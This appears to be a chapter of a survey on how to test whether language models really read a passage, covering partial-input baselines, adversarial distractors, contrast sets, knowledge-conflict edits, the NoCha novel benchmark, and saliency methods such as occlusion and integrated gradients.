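A general language model may answer without the passage for a different reason, which is that it knows the answer. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, measured this on six benchmarks built from Wikipedia. The figures below are for four small models from the OLMo family, whose training data are public:

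| Benchmark | Correct without the passage |
|---|---|
| WikiWhy (causes and effects) | 0–3% |
| SQuAD | 2–6% |
| HotpotQA | 3–9% |
| AdversarialQA (written to defeat a model) | 2–13% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 36–61% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (about half unanswerable) | 52–56% |

The two high figures probably have little to do with knowledge. Guessing gets about half of a set of yes-or-no questions right if the answers are evenly split. On SQuAD 2.0, the prompt allowed "unanswerable" as a reply, and a model that always gave it would get about half the marks. The low figures are more informative, but they come from models with at most 13 billion parameters. Larger models store many more facts, so their scores may not be similar. Yun and colleagues give an example of a model that gave Mike Medavoy as an answer without seeing any text.

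A model may also rely on having seen the passage before. Wikipedia editors constantly rewrite articles, so Wu and colleagues collected later versions of the benchmark passages and measured how similar each was in meaning to the version in a model's training data. They discarded every question the model could answer without a passage, sorted the rest into ten bands by similarity, and tested eight models.

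Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the familiar version. On BoolQ, one OLMo model's accuracy fell from 71.1 per cent in the most similar band to 12.5 per cent in one of the least similar. The decline was much gentler on HotpotQA. Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not eliminate the decline.

One objection is that editors may have deleted the information needed for the answer. For the extractive benchmarks, the researchers kept a passage only if it still contained an accepted answer, but for BoolQ they removed only very short passages. Their main safeguard was testing people on four of the benchmarks. People's accuracy did not fall consistently with similarity, so damaged passages are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

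The figure of 12.5 per cent still looks odd, since guessing on yes-or-no questions should do better. The filtering may explain this, because the researchers discarded the questions a model could answer unaided and kept those it got wrong or left unanswered. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its unaided answers would score close to zero. We would therefore expect a low score if the model fell back on those answers when the passage was unfamiliar. However, 12.5 per cent is also one right answer in eight, so the band may have held very few questions.

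Even allowing for this, the results are a problem for the consistency condition. A competent reader should be able to handle rewording by Wikipedia editors, and the people in the study did. The experiment required models with public training data, so nobody can repeat it on a closed model without the developer's help.

### Deleting one example from a puzzle

Removing a whole passage is a crude test, and the result is hard to interpret because a model may still answer from stored knowledge. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tried to remove just enough to make some questions unanswerable. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each puzzle provides an average of 16 phrases in an unfamiliar language, with English translations. Contestants use these to work out the language's rules and translate new phrases, and they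 need no prior knowledge of the language.

The researchers scored each example by the damage its removal would do:

D(j) = the number of questions that need a word found only in example j

One puzzle is about Pali, an ancient Indian language. Only its third example contains the word *hoti*, meaning "is", and two of the eight questions involve that word, so the example's damage score, D(3), is 2. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero. The researchers made two copies of every puzzle, one missing a randomly chosen example and the other missing the example with the highest damage score. They told three models to use only the information provided and to reply "N/A" if they could not answer.

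The table gives the average share of questions answered correctly, counting "N/A" as wrong:

| Model | Original | Random deletion | Targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 69.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 24.1% | 29.3% |

Only Gemini's drop from the original puzzles to the targeted deletions was statistically significant. Small drops are unsurprising, though, because a deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions. For the Pali puzzle, getting both damaged questions wrong would lower the score by at most 2/8, or 25 percentage points, and the deletion would leave most of the other questions unaffected.

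The models rarely switched to "N/A", which is more informative. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 never switched from an answer on the original to "N/A" on the altered version, Gemini did so twice, and Claude did so 21 times. Claude's 21 cases were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so its abstentions did not reflect how much the deletion had damaged the puzzle.

With every example removed, Gemini still averaged 27.0 per cent, GPT-5.4 17.3 per cent and Claude 15.1 per cent. The Olympiad publishes its puzzles online, so the models' training data may have included some of them with their answers. It may also have included other material on the languages.

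A model that answers a damaged question may not be using such knowledge, because Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that their criterion for "unsolvable" is approximate. It treats anything between two spaces as indivisible, so it does not count words that a solver could assemble from parts seen elsewhere. It also does not account for word order or grammar, so it can understate the damage as well as exaggerate it.

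One of the two damaged Pali questions asks for the English of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*. The puzzle supplies the words for "king", "god" and "village", and another example shows how to form a possessive, so a solver who has never seen *hoti* can reasonably guess "The king is the village's god". The other question asks for "The meaning of the world is god" in Pali. That requires *hoti*, which nothing left in the puzzle supplies. Gemini scored 88 per cent on this puzzle, or seven right answers out of eight, both before and after the deletion. It therefore got at least one of the damaged questions right, but the score alone is not enough to tell whether it was the one a solver could guess.

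As a second check, the researchers showed each model the original puzzle with its answers and asked whether those answers still followed from the altered version. Of the 46 puzzles that should have become partly unsolvable, Gemini identified 33, Claude 28 and GPT-5.4 only 23. The researchers then selected 21 puzzles that Gemini had classified as partly unsolvable after a deletion but on which it still scored at least as high as before. Its score rose on seven of them, including a Cherokee puzzle on which it went from 70 to 90 per cent.

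Some of these 21 cases are stronger evidence than others. In one, Gemini scored zero both times. The improvements may be noise, since each model attempted each version only once, and Gemini's score on another puzzle fell from 100 to 60 per cent after a deletion it had labelled harmless. The perfect scores are better evidence. Gemini answered every question correctly in the Welsh, Swedish and Estonian puzzles after targeted deletions it had labelled fatal, so it must have filled the gaps somehow. It could easily have learned the missing words from online text, where all three languages are well represented.

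### What success and failure establish

A model that answers correctly without the passage has another way to reach the answer, but it may not use it when the passage is present. Either the passage or the other route may be enough on its own. To find out which one the model relies on, an evaluator has to make the two lead to different answers, for instance by replacing a fact in the passage.

The inference is even weaker when the partial-input model is a separate one, trained for the purpose. Its success shows that the dataset contains a regularity that predicts answers from partial input, but it doesn't show that another model learned this regularity. Lai and colleagues' results suggest that another model is more likely to have learned it if it is simple and common in the training data.

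Many evaluators discard every question that a model can answer without the passage. This removes the most obvious source of misleading scores, but the remaining questions are no longer typical. They include more obscure facts and more questions on which the model's first guess is wrong, as in the BoolQ results. They also differ from model to model, so two models filtered separately are tested on different questions.

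Failure without the passage is even easier to over-interpret. Suppose that in a multiple-choice test the right option is always the one that repeats a name from the first sentence of the passage. A model with the full input could get every question right by matching that name. Neither partial-input test would reveal this shortcut, because a model without the passage could not identify the name and a model without the options would have nothing to choose from. The single-word statistics of Gardner and colleagues would not detect it either, since no particular name favours any answer.

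Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber made this argument in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), using artificial datasets with patterns that no partial-input model could detect. They also found a real case in SNLI, where some examples had seemed free of shortcuts because a model that saw only the second sentence got them wrong. When the researchers added trivial patterns from the first sentence, the model solved 15 per cent of these examples.

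SQuAD has the same weakness. Its main shortcut is matching words between the question and the passage, so it looked well constructed when Kaushik and Lipton withheld one or the other. A test has to keep both to expose that shortcut, as Sugawara and colleagues did when they replaced every word with a code.

A model can also fail because the altered input is unlike its training data. BERT's F1 on SQuAD fell from 91.5 to 62.1 when the words in each sentence were shuffled, but rose to 82.4 after it was trained on shuffled text. About two-thirds of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar input rather than the loss of word order. On HotpotQA, the model trained on shuffled sentences scored 66.8, slightly more than the 63.6 it had scored on normal text.

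Retraining a large language model for every removal is rarely practical, and testing one without retraining raises a similar problem because the result depends on the wording of the prompt. A model instructed to reply "unanswerable" when it lacks information may withhold an answer it could have given, while one instructed to give its best guess will show more of what it can do. An evaluator who wants to measure what a model could do without the passage should ask for a guess. Instructing the model to abstain tests whether it can detect that the passage is missing something, and the linguistics puzzles suggest that a model can be poor at this even when its answers are good.

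## Changing the text and checking that the answer follows

An evaluator can also keep the passage complete and change part of it. The model then receives something close to ordinary text, and the expected reasoning predicts what its new answer should be. The film question, which asks whether *Blind Shaft* (2003) or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* (1932) came out earlier, allows three kinds of edit:

| Edit | Correct answer afterwards | What a wrong answer would suggest |
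|---|---|---|
| Add a sentence about a third film, from 1920 | *The Mask of Fu Manchu*, as before | The model looks for the earliest date without checking which film it belongs to |
| Replace "earlier" with "later" | *Blind Shaft* | The model ignores the comparison word |
| Replace 1932 with 2010 | *Blind Shaft* | The model already knows when the film came out and ignores the passage |

### Adding a sentence that should not matter

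Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added distracting sentences to SQuAD passages. In one passage, John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question was which quarterback was 38 in that game. An ensemble of BiDAF networks correctly answered "John Elway". When Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

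They produced such sentences in four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the steps were:

1. Change the question's details, using opposites and similar names: "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one: "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
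4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

This often left several usable sentences, and the researchers kept whichever one lowered the tested model's score most. The average F1 of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models they examined most closely, 96.6 per cent of the new wrong answers were words taken from the added sentence.

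People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but that score takes the worst of several attempts, so a single careless slip counts as a failure. The comparison is fairer when the researchers picked one sentence at random: people scored 89.2, a loss of about 3 points, and the models averaged 46.6, a loss of about 29. These models, which all predate BERT, apparently relied heavily on matching words.

Irrelevant text still causes trouble for language models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 of them 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics. Each problem had a second version with an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. The models answered each version five times with a request for a full explanation and five times without one:

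| | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% |
| Explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% |

Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models and rose by 0.2 points for the other. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy but did not detectably reduce the drop caused by the passage, and models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode. When the models had to explain their answers, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 57.9 to 45.9 per cent, so the passage affected their reasoning as well as their final answers.

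These problems require a long derivation rather than finding an answer in a text. The result shows that irrelevant material can disrupt a model's reasoning, but it is only indirect evidence about reading. Graduate students might also lose marks if their exam included the same passages.

### Making a small change that should alter the answer

A model that gave the same answer whatever the passage said would never fall for a distractor, so evaluators also need edits that change the correct answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) proposes that the creators of a benchmark slightly alter questions from their own test set. The paper calls the resulting group of similar questions a contrast set. The creators should write the edits without looking at a model's answers, so that the edits do not target one model's weaknesses.

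In one passage from Quoref, a benchmark of questions about coreference, the secret agent Matt Helm has to stop the sinister Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". The question is who is armed. The edited passage reads "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", which points to Tung-Tze.

Counterfactual edits must change the correct answer, while contrast sets may include some edits that don't. Ray Choudhury and colleagues call their edits counterfactual and say that these have to change the answer, "unlike for contrast sets". That phrase could suggest that contrast sets keep the answer the same, but Gardner and colleagues define them as small changes that "(typically) change the gold label", meaning the correct answer. They call adversarial examples, such as Jia and Liang's distractors, almost the opposite of contrast sets, because adversarial examples leave the correct answer unchanged.

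Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, including four reading benchmarks. ROPES, the one not yet mentioned, requires readers to apply what a passage explains to a new situation. The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and accuracy for BoolQ:

| Benchmark and model | Original questions | Edited questions | Sets with every version correct | People, original and edited |
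|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% | Not tested |
| Quoref, XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% | 95.2 and 88.4 |
| ROPES, RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6% | 76.0 and 73.0 |
| BoolQ, RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% | Not tested |

In this table, people lost 6.8 points on Quoref and XLNet lost 15.1. The edited questions may have been harder or less clear, which could account for nearly half of the model's drop. On ROPES, people lost only 3 points and the model lost 15. The people tested were the researchers, though none of them answered questions they had written. Ordinary readers might have found the edits harder.

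Model performance fell most on DROP, which had no human comparison. The model scored 67.5 F1 on edits that added a reasoning step, which makes a question harder for anyone, but only 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events. The original questions about wars usually mentioned events in the same order as the passage. A model could use that order as a cue, and the edits removed the cue by rearranging the events or swapping their dates.

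### Scoring the original and the edit together

The fourth column of the table gives group scores, like those Dunietz and colleagues used for reworded questions. To see why they matter, suppose a test contains many pairs of film questions. The two questions in each pair are identical except that one contains "earlier" and the other "later". In half of the pairs, the question names the older film first. Four methods would score as follows:

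| Method | Single questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the earlier film | 50% | 0% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 25% |
| Pick the second film named for "earlier", the first for "later" | 50% | 50% |
| Compare the dates as the question requires | 100% | 100% |

A model that always picks the earlier film gets every "earlier" question right and every "later" question wrong, so it never gets both questions in a pair right. If each question is scored separately, this model gets about the same score as one that guesses.

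The third method completes a pair whenever the question names the older film second. The evaluator can expose it by adding two more versions of each question with the films named in the opposite order. The method then always gets two of the four versions right, so it never completes a set. A model that guesses completes one set in 16.

These scores are hard to compare across benchmarks because the score a model would get by guessing depends on the size of the set. Gardner and colleagues' sets average almost five edits for BoolQ and fewer than two for Quoref.

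### Reversing comparisons and redirecting pronouns

Ray Choudhury and colleagues applied counterfactual edits to the two skills for which they had written out the reasoning steps. For the comparison skill, they swapped "earlier" with "later" and "older" with "younger", and replaced "first" with "later" and "more recently" with "earlier". These words all appeared in the training data. In a second test, they used replacements that did not appear in the training questions, such as "longer ago" and "more junior".

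For coreference, they edited 100 Quoref passages by hand. In one, the composer Górecki says that he had a grandfather in Dachau and an aunt in Auschwitz, and the model has to give the last name of the person who had an aunt in Auschwitz. They removed Górecki's aunt, gave him a nephew named Mike Wazowski, and then added that "he" had an aunt in Auschwitz. The correct answer changes from Górecki to Wazowski, but Górecki's name stays in the passage.

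The F1 scores for the five models were:

| Model | Comparison, original | Reversed, familiar words | Reversed, unseen words | Coreference, original | Coreference, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 39.2 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
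| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 67.2 | 29.4 |

In the comparison tests, the models received only the sentences marked as supporting facts. RoBERTa-large performed about the same when given whole paragraphs, scoring 98.7, 96.4 and 74.8.

These scores are averages over separate questions, but they limit how often a model can have got both versions right. If we treat F1 as the share of correct answers, RoBERTa-large missed 0.6 per cent of the original comparison questions and 1.1 per cent of the reversed ones, so it must have answered both versions correctly in at least 98.3 per cent of the pairs. For coreference, the same calculation gives between 62.7 and 70.7 per cent.

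RoBERTa-large therefore used the comparison word, at least when the word was familiar, since no method that ignores it could answer both versions. The researchers concluded from the drop to 77.2 that the models had learned particular words instead of the general idea of comparison. Guessing between two films would score about 50, so RoBERTa-large kept only a little over half of its advantage over guessing, and BERT-base kept very little.

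Their third condition for competence, consistency, requires a model to cope with changes that would not trouble a competent person. It is doubtful that these changes fit that description. The list of unseen replacements in the paper's appendix includes "less recently" for both "first" and "earlier". The film that came out less recently is the one that came out earlier, so this edit does not change the correct answer. If the scoring assumed that it did, a model that understood the question would have lost marks. Other replacements, such as "thereafter" for "earlier", produce strange questions like "Which film came out thereafter?"

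The researchers did not test people on the edited questions. The drop to 77.2 is a good reason to suspect the models failed the consistency condition, but faulty questions caused an unknown part of the drop. A cleaner test would remove the faulty replacements and ask a few people to answer the remaining questions.

The coreference result is more convincing. RoBERTa-large lost 21 points and BERT-large lost 35, whereas people lost about 7 on Gardner and colleagues' edits to the same benchmark. The two sets of edits differ, so the comparison is rough, but the edits would have to be very confusing to explain a loss of 35 points. By the researchers' own standard, BERT-large did not reliably identify who "he" referred to.

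However, a model could pass this test without resolving the pronoun. The researchers designed the edit to catch models that pick the name mentioned most often, but "Mike Wazowski" is also the name closest to "an aunt in Auschwitz" in the edited passage, so a model that picks the nearest name would answer correctly. Naming another person between Wazowski and the aunt would test for that shortcut too.

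### When the passage contradicts what a model knows

Replacing a true fact in a passage with a false one tests whether the model answers from the passage or from stored knowledge. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) automated these replacements for Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. One passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

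They included only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model answers 100 edited questions. It gives the original answer to 20, the substitute to 48 and something else to 32. Its ratio is 20/(20 + 48) = 0.29. The ratio leaves out the 32 other answers, so a low ratio does not mean that the model read the passage correctly.

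Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a model that writes its answers instead of copying a span. They then trained it again with edited passages included:

| Questions | Ratio, ordinary training | Ratio, edited passages added |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the training set | 29.5% | 2.6% |
| New questions with answers seen in training | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| New questions with answers not seen in training | 1.5% | 0.0% |
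| Questions about news articles | 9.3% | 0.6% |

T5 mostly fell back on answers it had seen during fine-tuning. The ratio for those answers rose from below 15 per cent to at least 50 per cent as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. An extractive model almost never gave the original answer, because it could no longer copy the word from the text. But it chose another wrong answer at least 15 per cent of the time, so the edit had disrupted it in a different way.

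People had trouble with some of the edited passages too. Annotators picked the intended answer in 82 per cent of edited passages, compared with 91 per cent of original ones, and judged 84 per cent of the substitutions grammatical. Automatic replacement produced sentences such as one saying that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile". The model wrongly answered "the oiled bird", but it is hard to say how a sensible reader should respond to such a passage.

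This helps to explain why later studies disagree. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) summarises Longpre and colleagues as finding that models kept their stored answer 47 per cent of the time, and contrasts this with a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues in which models followed the text 96 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and the paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A model that rejects a clumsy edit may well follow a document that presents the same false fact convincingly.

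The same paper cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent when plausible text contradicted the model's stored knowledge. The task called for that knowledge, so following the text was a mistake, though it would have been correct in a reading test. An evaluator should therefore tell the model which source to use before counting either answer as an error.

The measured effect of changing the text also depends on who judges the answers. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from true and false data about Czech and Slovak subjects. One language model judge rated the output from false data only 0.05 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5, while another judge found an effect three to four times larger. The effect may be small partly because models know less about local subjects, so the false data contradicts less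 of what they know. Reading tests with short, fixed answers largely avoid the need to choose a judge.

If a passage mentions Germany twice and the evaluator replaces only one mention, the passage contradicts itself and the model has to choose between the two statements. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) treats contradictions between pieces of text as a separate category from contradictions between text and memory. Longpre and colleagues replaced every occurrence of the answer, but a passage can also identify Germany indirectly, for instance by mentioning Berlin. A model that answers "Germany" may then have inferred it from the passage.

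### True and false claims about novels

With longer texts, researchers can test whether a model can combine information from many places. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, a benchmark built from 67 novels, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. Readers of each book wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. In one pair on NoCha's website, the true claim is that a character called Nusis cannot work out what type of portal a key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The supposed key turns out to be a cure for poisoning.

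The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. Random guessing gets 25 per cent of pairs right. GPT-4o did best, with 55.8 per cent, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4. None of the five open models beat guessing. A model that labels every claim true gets half of the claims right but no pairs, so a score below 25 per cent suggests that the model favours one label.

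The human score of 97.4 per cent is for single claims. If people's errors on the two claims in a pair were unrelated, they would get about 95 per cent of pairs right, still far above GPT-4o. For a sample of the pairs, annotators recorded how much of the book a reader would need. The models averaged 59.8 per cent on pairs that depend on a sentence or two and 41.6 per cent on those that depend on the whole book.

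These models are now old. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether invented backstories fit a novel's characters, says that language models have "largely conquered" the public part of NoCha. Its figures suggest that reading the books contributed little to this success. GPT-4o labelled 80.2 per cent of the public claims correctly without being given the books, and 73.8 per cent when given 20 excerpts chosen by a search program. Guessing would earn 50 per cent because this test scored claims separately. People scored 97 per cent.

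The public part consists of classic novels that are out of copyright, and a model may have learned both the books and a lot of commentary on them. The remark is therefore weak evidence of how well newer models would do on the unpublished claims about recent books. The recent books also become less useful as a test of reading once they or their reviews enter the training data. Pair scoring cannot prevent this, since a model that remembers the plot can label both claims correctly.

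Changing the names in a famous novel may not stop a model from answering from memory. Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels whose names another benchmark had changed, and the model recognised the original novels and identified the changed names. To rule out memory, an evaluator has to change events that matter to the answer or use an unpublished text.

### Checking the edits and keeping them out of training

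Many of these problems come from wrong or doubtful answer keys. Evaluators usually guard against them by having several people answer each edited question and discarding the questions they disagree on. This is slow, so evaluators may want to use language models instead. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines model-based checking for pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and points out that the checking models belong to the same family as the models under test. The same risk applies to reading comprehension. If the checking model cannot follow "even though he is armed", it may reject a fair question as ambiguous, and the benchmark would lose the questions that similar models get wrong.

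Training a model on examples like those in a test can also make the test uninformative. Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on passages with distractors generated by the first three of their four steps, and its F1 on the distractor test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the test by putting the distractor at the start of the passage instead of the end and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". BiDAF's score fell to 39.2, while a model with ordinary training scored 34.3. BiDAF had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid a few names.

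Longpre and colleagues had better results from training on edited passages. This lowered the memorisation ratio and raised exact match on unedited passages by 7.1 points for new questions with unfamiliar answers and by 4.4 points for news articles. The gains on unedited passages are better evidence that T5 had learned to rely more on the text than the lower ratio is, since the ratio might have fallen only because T5 had learned to expect substitutions.

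Evaluators who publish their edits should assume that later models may train on them. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of NoCha private for this reason, and Akimitsu withholds the economics problems while publishing the design. Evaluators can also hold back a second kind of edit, such as distractors in a new position, and compare scores on the two kinds. Gardner and colleagues stress that a contrast set can show where a model goes wrong but cannot confirm that it is right, because nobody can write every variation of a question.

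## Measuring which words the answer depended on

Edits show how a model responds when the text changes. To learn what the model used to answer the original question, an evaluator can calculate a saliency score for each word, which measures how much the word contributed to the answer, and compare the scores with the expected reasoning. In the film question, "earlier" should score high and "or" should score low. Software can do this for thousands of questions, whereas people usually have to write edits by hand.

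### Scoring a single word

Occlusion is the simpler of the two main methods. Software replaces one word with a placeholder, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the original answer falls. In this invented example, the model answers *The Mask of Fu Manchu*:

| Word masked | Probability of the answer | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| "earlier" | 0.55 | 0.35 |
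| "1932" | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "or" | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Occlusion can miss a word if another word gives the model the same clue, as "pre-Code" and "1932" do if the model knows what "pre-Code" means. Masking either word alone would barely change the model's output, so both would score near zero even though the model needs one of them.

The other method, integrated gradients, comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so software can change a word gradually instead of removing it. A gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as one of those numbers changes. The method starts from a baseline, such as a text made up of placeholders, and moves in small steps to the real text, adding up the gradients on the way:

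IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In this formula, f is the model's output, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline and i is the position of one number in the input. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the real text. The integral is the average gradient along that path, and the formula multiplies it by the total change in xᵢ. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the method divides the whole change in output among the inputs. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, but how to choose the baseline remains an open question.

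The two methods can give different scores even when both work as intended. Take a toy model with two inputs, each equal to 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose the output is 1 only when both words are present (f = x₁x₂), or alternatively when at least one is (f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂):

| Rule | Occlusion score for each word | Integrated gradients score for each word |
|---|---|---|
| Both words needed | 1 | 0.5 |
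| Either word enough | 0 | 0.5 |

The gradient for each word rises from 0 to 1 along the path under the first rule and falls from 1 to 0 under the second. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so integrated gradients cannot distinguish the two rules. Occlusion can, but it gives no credit to either word when either one alone is enough.

For real models, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises two further objections: gradients measure sensitivity to tiny changes, which need not match the effect of removing a word, and masked text is unlike the text a model learned from. The second problem should be milder for BERT, because its pretraining included filling in masked words.

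### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a tool highlights "Leo Strauss", "He" and "born" to explain why a model answered "Germany". Most people would find this convincing, even if the model had not relied on those words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because they would need to know how the model worked, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation.

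Even an explanation that helps people may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

This makes saliency scores hard to interpret when comparing them with the expected reasoning. If "earlier" gets a low score, the model may have ignored the word, or the saliency method may have failed to detect its influence. A high score is also ambiguous, since the method might give such words high scores whatever the model does. The evaluator needs separate evidence that the scores are faithful, and agreement with human annotators cannot provide it.

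Removing the highlighted words can provide some. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures for a set of words that supposedly explains an answer:

- Comprehensiveness = probability of the answer with the full text − probability without those words
- Sufficiency = probability of the answer with the full text − probability with only those words

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.30 with the chosen words removed, and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the drop from 0.90 to 0.30, which is 0.60, and sufficiency is the drop from 0.90 to 0.85, which is 0.05. A faithful set of words should have high comprehensiveness, because the model needed the words, and low sufficiency, because they were nearly enough by themselves.

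DeYoung and colleagues used these measures to compare three ways of scoring words. Attention uses the weights with which a network combines information from different words. The second way uses simple gradients. LIME repeatedly changes the text at random and fits a simple model to the results. On the reading benchmark MultiRC, they removed or kept between 1 and 50 per cent of the words, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaged the results:

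| Scoring method | Agreement with human annotators | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradients | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random scores | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention agreed best with the annotators, but removing its top words had little more effect than removing random ones. LIME agreed least of the three, but removing its top words had by far the largest effect. The comparison favors LIME, because it chooses words by changing the text and the measures work in much the same way. The results are therefore better evidence that a method's plausibility and faithfulness can differ than that LIME is the best method.

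Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, instead of rejecting it after one counterexample.

### The alignment score

Ray Choudhury and colleagues combined saliency scores with their counterfactual edits. They say that the two kinds of evidence align on a question if:

- the model gives exactly the right answer to both the original and the edited version, and
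- the words that should matter have a significantly higher average saliency score than the words that should not, according to a one-tailed t-test at the 5 per cent level.

The alignment score is the percentage of questions on which this happens. The researchers interpret a high score as evidence that the explanations are faithful and that the model follows the expected steps.

They calculated saliency with both occlusion and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients produce a list of numbers for each word, which the researchers had to reduce to a single score. They tried three ways of doing this and tested them with a control, in which they split the words into two groups at random. A test at the 5 per cent level should find a significant difference between such groups about 5 per cent of the time by chance. The researchers chose the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which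 produced a significant difference for 5.2 to 7.3 per cent of questions. The other two methods did so for 11.3 to 28.9 per cent, and occlusion did so for 5.6 to 8.2 per cent.

This control cannot rule out every bias. The random groups contain a mixture of words, while the real test compares "earlier" with words such as "which" and "or". A method that gives high scores to all informative words would therefore pass the control and still favour "earlier". The L2 norm also discards the sign of the numbers, so a word that counted against the model's answer could score as high as one that supported it.

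The alignment scores for the five models were:

| Model | Comparison, integrated gradients | Comparison, occlusion | Coreference, integrated gradients | Coreference, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33.8 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT-large | 34.1 | 65.9 | 12.5 | 58.3 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 | 69.0 | 21.4 | 42.9 |
| BERT-medium | 82.2 | 42.0 | 81.8 | 36.4 |
| BERT-small | 86.3 | 16.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |

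The smallest model relied on the right words most often and the largest models least often when measured with integrated gradients. Occlusion gave roughly the opposite ranking.

The paper defines the score as a share of all the questions in a dataset, but the figures do not fit that definition. BERT-small scored 45.3 F1 on the reversed comparison questions, so it cannot have answered both versions correctly for 86.3 per cent of the questions. The researchers must have calculated the percentages over the pairs that each model got right. The models' scores therefore cover different questions, and sometimes very few. BERT-small's F1 on the 100 edited coreference passages was 29.4, so its coreference scores cover at most 29 pairs.

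### Two explanations for the disagreement

Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients do not reliably capture how these models reach their answers, and that occlusion does better. This fits the results of the edits, where the larger models did best when the comparison was reversed.

The way the scores were calculated supports the criticism of integrated gradients but also counts against occlusion. Any model that answers both versions of a comparison question correctly must be using the comparison word, so a reliable method should give every model a score near 100. Integrated gradients gave RoBERTa-large 33.8, and occlusion gave BERT-small 16.3. The t-test may explain part of the shortfall, because it often compares one word with a few others and can easily miss a real difference.

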